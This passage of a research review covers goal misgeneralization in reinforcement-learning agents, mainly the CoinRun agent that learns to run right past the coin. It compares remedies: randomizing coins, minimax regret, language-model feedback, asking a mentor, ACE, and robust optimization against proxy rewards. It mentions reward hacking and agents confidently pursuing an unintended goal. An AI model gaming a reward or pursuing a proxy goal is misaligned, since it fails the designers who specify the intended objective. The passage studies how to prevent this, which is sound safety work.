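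GPT-4 Turbo was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, though it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this gap as promising for supervising agents on tasks that the supervisor cannot do. Current models would presumably do much better at both judging paths and solving mazes. However, GPT-4 Turbo did not have to work out the intended goal, because the designer stated in the prompt that the mouse should reach the cheese and marked the cheese on a text map.

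### Asking a mentor

Trinh and colleagues let the fixed-coin agent ask for help on random-coin levels, without changing its goal. Whenever it asked, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was the expert agent mentioned earlier, which had trained on those levels with the true reward.

The researchers first tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action. They set the thresholds on fixed-coin levels so that the agent would ask for help on a chosen percentage of steps, then tested each setting on 1,000 random-coin levels. The agent scored higher with every measure than it did without help, and no measure was clearly better than the others.

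The agent mostly asked for help after it had run past the coin and reached the far right wall, where the level would normally have ended. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. This makes sense for an agent that has learned to go right, because it can keep going right past a coin and becomes uncertain only once it reaches the wall.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what pictures from fixed-coin levels look like and flags unusual ones. It was barely better than the uncertainty measures when it used raw pictures, but clearly better when it used the agent's internal features. Asking the mentor for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the uncertainty measures. Random requests come throughout a level, when the mentor can still steer the agent to the coin. The better detector also asked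 throughout the level, but its requests showed no link to the coin's appearance.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over to an expert, across 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again surprisingly strong. The paper's CoinRun test made the levels harder but did not move the coin, so it provides little evidence about goals.

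Two papers from 2026 suggest that agents can learn when to ask, but that uncertainty remains a poor signal of a changed goal. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that training a language-model agent to ask useful questions on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. That agent learned to notice when it lacked information, whereas the problem with a CoinRun agent is that it heads for the wall confidently.

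*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a situation closer to CoinRun's moved coin. In a small pilot, an agent could ask a language model for advice, and the goal moved partway through. The agent's uncertainty did not reveal the change quickly enough. This evidence is weak because the agent had nearly used up its advice budget by the time the goal moved and averaged fewer than two calls afterward.

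### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | Extra information | New conditions seen in training? | Reward there? | Output | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random coins in some levels | Levels with a moved coin | Yes | Yes, from the game | One policy | CoinRun; a similar test in the corner maze |
| Minimax regret | Separating levels, or edits that create them; a regret estimate | Yes | Yes, from the game | One policy | Three grid mazes |
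| Language-model feedback | The goal in words; runs with moved cheese | By the reward model, but not by the agent as it learns | Only the language model's preferences | One policy | Original corner maze |
| Asking a mentor | An expert on call during use | No, but the mentor trained there | None for the agent; yes for the mentor | The old policy with help | CoinRun |
| ACE | Unlabelled frames; somewhere to practise; one human answer | Yes | None from the game | Two candidate rewards, then one policy | CoinRun |

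### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The remedies have not been compared on a common test. Minimax regret has no CoinRun score, and the language-model experiment used a maze in which the cheese's position usually varied somewhat during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report average reward on 256 new mazes, some of which cannot be solved, so even a perfect agent would score below the maximum.

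The ACE and mentor scores both come from random-coin levels, and at 10 points per coin, ACE's coin rate of 71.70% would be an average reward of 7.17. But a mentored agent's score depends on how often it may ask its mentor for help, which complicates the comparison. An agent that asks on 10% of steps needs about 20 expert actions in a 200-step level, or about a million over the 50,000 levels of ACE's final test. ACE needed one human answer but also extra practice. The mentored agent had never practised on random-coin levels, although its mentor had.

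Ranking the remedies would therefore require knowing how much effort each kind of information takes to obtain. Placing the coin randomly is the obvious choice in CoinRun, where providing the correct reward takes almost no effort, but perhaps not in environments where people have to supply that reward.

### When a list of goals would still be useful

A method that lists several goals is most useful when the designer can observe new situations but has no trustworthy reward for them. Minimax regret could make training worse in that case, because if the programmed reward is wrong on a few rare levels, the adversary may find those levels and train the agent on them repeatedly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards can be wrong in such corner cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain there. A set of candidate rewards could represent that uncertainty.

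A list of candidate goals also helps a designer who hasn't noticed the ambiguity. She can tell a language model to prefer runs that reach the cheese only if she already knows that she means the cheese and not the corner. The first step of Nait El Barj and Sautory's experiment suggests another way to produce the list. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo named eight ways the training might fail, including a change in the cheese's position. These were risky situations, not reward functions, but a designer could use them to write candidate goals or to decide which unlabelled frames to collect for ACE.

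If nobody can yet choose between the candidate rewards, the agent can train against all of them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a policy against every plausible reward that correlates well enough with the true one. A simple version for CoinRun would maximise the lower of the expected rewards for "get the coin" and "go right".

In the earlier example, an agent stands next to a coin partway through a level. If it runs on, it has a 90% chance of reaching the wall and then a 20% chance of getting back to the coin. The best compromise is to take the coin at once about 42% of the time and run on otherwise. The agent then achieves each goal about 52% of the time, whereas an agent maximising the average of the two rewards got the coin only 18% of the time. The compromise protects the designer from a very bad result under either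 goal, but an agent that knew she meant the coin could take it every time.
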